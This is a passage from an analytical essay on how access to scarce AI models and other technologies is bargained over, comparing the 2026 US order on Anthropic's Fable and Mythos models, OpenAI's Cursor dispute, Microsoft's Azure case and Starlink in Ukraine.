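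It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote access to software generally isn't an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that access by a foreigner in the United States counts only if they receive a "release" of the technology itself, and Fable's users never see its weights or source code.

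The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on large numbers of its answers. But the regulations on releases to foreigners in the United States don't cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Department explicit power over remote access, which suggests its supporters think the Department lacks it now.

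Such letters are also quick to issue. Commerce under secretary Kessler said they don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences, according to S&P Global.

#### How it ended

The government relented in two steps. On 26 June, it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and about 100 US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure regained access. On 30 June, it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

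In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. The order lasted 18 days, but the resulting agreement gave the government a say in the release of models that didn't exist yet.

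The government was better able to wait than Anthropic, which couldn't sell its two best models during the talks and had no other government to turn to. The shutdown did hurt US organisations that relied on Mythos 5, which may be why they regained access first. It also weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users still lost access when Washington ordered the cutoff.

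Customers mostly had to switch to another model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find every tool that called the suspended models, including tools that automatically adopt the newest version. Claude Opus 4.8 was an easy replacement because it came from the same developer, but a company might first need to check its promises to clients, its rules on data and its testing procedures. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later.

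The government punished Anthropic in February for restricting Claude too much, but in June it thought the company restricted its models too little. Both positions make sense if the government wanted the final say. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

### Many substitutes: OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose between AI models from several developers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November.

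OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI explains in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it didn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It accuses Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and points out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, broke OpenAI's terms by using OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but refused to supply any new models, including Astra, in the meantime.

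Only part of this was about safety. OpenAI said it had to make sure customers used Astra responsibly, but a ban on training rival models with its outputs mainly protects its business. OpenAI and Musk had also spent the year fighting in court.

Cursor could have coped without OpenAI. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share of Cursor's model traffic at about 5 percent, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). He had a reason to make the share sound small, but Cursor also had substitutes in Claude and its own models. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic quickly promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

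Programmers who wanted to keep using OpenAI's models could install OpenAI's coding extension or pay OpenAI directly and connect their account to Cursor. The second option didn't work with autocomplete, background agents and several other features, but it meant OpenAI's models would have stayed available in a SpaceX product even if OpenAI had cut off Cursor. OpenAI would have lost the custom contract it normally relies on to control large partners, although it would have had a direct relationship with each user.

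On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it. The two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, got access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says it received stronger protections over how customers can use its models and their outputs.

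SpaceX clearly gained, because it received the model that OpenAI had refused to supply. OpenAI's gain is hard to judge, since neither company has published the protections or the financial terms. OpenAI credits "important technical progress" by the two teams. If they found a way to detect or prevent distillation, allowing access became less risky for OpenAI and required less trust in SpaceX. The result fits the bargaining models fairly well, since both sides could manage without the deal, neither could dictate terms, and both were better off with a compromise.

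### Microsoft and Starlink

Two disputes over other technologies went further, because in each of them the supplier did cut off or limit a military customer.

In August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In September, after an internal review, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it provided to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. By then Unit 8200 had moved the data, according to the Guardian, whose sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft enforced its terms on its own servers, but this may not have stopped the surveillance.

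An intelligence unit can move stored recordings to another company's servers without changing them, but replacing an AI model is harder because the new model's behavior has to be tested. Microsoft also ran the service itself and could switch it off, whereas Anthropic couldn't switch off the copy of Claude on the Department of War's networks.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had no close substitute when Ukraine began to depend on it in 2022. Musk later confirmed that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it near Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones, according to Reuters. Ukraine objected but kept using the service, and that June the Pentagon said it was buying Starlink for Ukraine.

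SpaceX could enforce its limits more precisely than an AI developer can. A satellite operator knows where a terminal is and can refuse to serve an area, but a developer often can't recognise a forbidden use from the prompt. Starlink is also harder to catch up with, because a competitor has to launch hundreds or thousands of satellites, while an AI developer's rivals may catch up in months.

### What customers do about scarcity

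Buying from several vendors is the simplest protection. It worked for Cursor and is also the Department of War's strategy. But it helps little if all the vendors have the same restriction, as with advanced cyber functions. It is also difficult for customers who get their AI through another company's product. For example, Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, has made Claude the default model in its products. Tunguz, an investor, argues that buyers now have to negotiate for the right to change such a default.

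Customers can also **fund a second source**. Germany paid for Ukraine to use satellite internet from the French company Eutelsat, but Reuters reported in April 2025 that the service connected fewer than a thousand terminals, compared with tens of thousands for Starlink. A second source that small can keep a few essential services running but can't replace the first. In AI, some of the money comes from a supplier, the chip maker Nvidia, which has committed $26 billion over five years to open-weight models. Tunguz sees this as a way for Nvidia to protect itself from its largest customers, who might otherwise control access to the best models.

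**Running an open-weight model** removes the developer's power to cut off access, but other people can still interfere. Cursor based its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, Cursor said it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Some open-weight developers have also begun to set conditions. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review if they host the model commercially.

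Suppliers may begin to see a customer that builds its own model as a competitor. SpaceX develops the Grok models, which Cursor helped to train, and OpenAI worried that SpaceX would misuse its technology. Building a model can therefore endanger a customer's access to better models before its own is good enough to replace them.

Governments can legislate, but new laws could either increase or reduce the supply of substitutes. The House committees want a national programme to develop American open-weight models, with government computing power and lawful access to advanced US models for training. They also propose banning Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. Until the programme produced a competitive model, the ban would give federal contractors fewer alternatives and American developers more bargaining power.

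### Does scarcity favour safety?

A careful developer can insist on stricter conditions when customers have no other supplier. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public for two months, which would have had little effect if an unrestricted equivalent had been on sale. Microsoft's decision would have done much more to stop the surveillance if no other cloud company could have stored Unit 8200's recordings.

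But a careless supplier has the same power. In the earlier bargaining example, the customer would accept a loss of up to 17 before leaving, whatever caused the loss. If the customer were a hospital, the developer could use that power to impose strict safeguards, or to refuse the hospital an audit, advance notice of model changes, and any explanation of a dangerous mistake. If a rival model caught up, the hospital could insist on some of these protections.

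Anthropic's policy on Fable data is a smaller example. The company keeps customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and concedes that this "carries real costs for us with customers". A developer that didn't care about safety could demand the same data for commercial reasons, and customers without a good alternative would have to accept that demand too.

A supplier's restrictions can do harm even when the supplier is careful. Every organisation that Anthropic kept off the Mythos list had to find its software flaws with weaker tools. The net effect on safety depends on how many attacks the restriction prevented and how many flaws it left unpatched, and nobody has published an estimate of either. SpaceX's limits on Starlink may have reduced the risk of a wider war, but they also let a private company decide where a country under invasion could fight back.

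A supplier with few substitutes is therefore better able to impose the conditions it wants. This helps safety only if the supplier, or someone with power over it, is careful. When the customer is the careful one, having many substitutes does more for safety, because the customer can leave a supplier that takes too many risks.

### The cases side by side

Six cases are too few to measure how much substitutes matter, and these six include only cases that became public. Disputes tend to become public when one side is angry, famous or answerable to voters. Bargaining power probably matters most when customers quietly accept a developer's condition or get an exception by threatening to leave, but outsiders rarely hear about those cases.

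The cases differ in more than the number of substitutes. Cursor's new owner was a competitor that OpenAI had fought in court, Microsoft was under pressure from the press and its own staff, and the White House took part in the decisions about Mythos. Any of these differences could explain an outcome that looks like an effect of the number of substitutes.

| Case | Condition | Substitutes | Cost of switching | What customers did | Whose terms held |
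|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, from April 2026 | Only approved organisations get access | Few, and the closest rival adopted a similar limit | Small for outsiders, but they had no equivalent to switch to | Approved organisations used it, and a few outsiders got in without permission | Anthropic's, with pressure from the White House |
| Astra's full cyber functions, from September 2026 | Only a small group of testers gets access | Few, mainly Mythos 5, with its own limits | Depends on approval from another developer | Others had to use the version that refuses advanced cyber requests | OpenAI's |
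| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No access for foreign nationals | Older Claude models and rivals for most work, few for advanced cyber work | Finding, rerouting and retesting every affected tool | Most had to use other models, and one sued | The government's, until it withdrew the order after 18 days |
| OpenAI and Cursor, August to December 2026 | No access after 12 November because of distrust of the new owner | Many | Low for Cursor, some lost features for users who connected their own accounts | Negotiated | A compromise, on unpublished terms |
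| Microsoft and the Israeli unit, 2025 | No mass surveillance of civilians | Several large cloud companies | Moving a very large archive | Reportedly moved its data | Microsoft's on its own servers, perhaps nobody's elsewhere |
| Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 to 2023 | No service in some areas and limits on controlling drones | Almost none | Replacing tens of thousands of terminals, with no equal network available | Objected but kept using it | Mostly SpaceX's |
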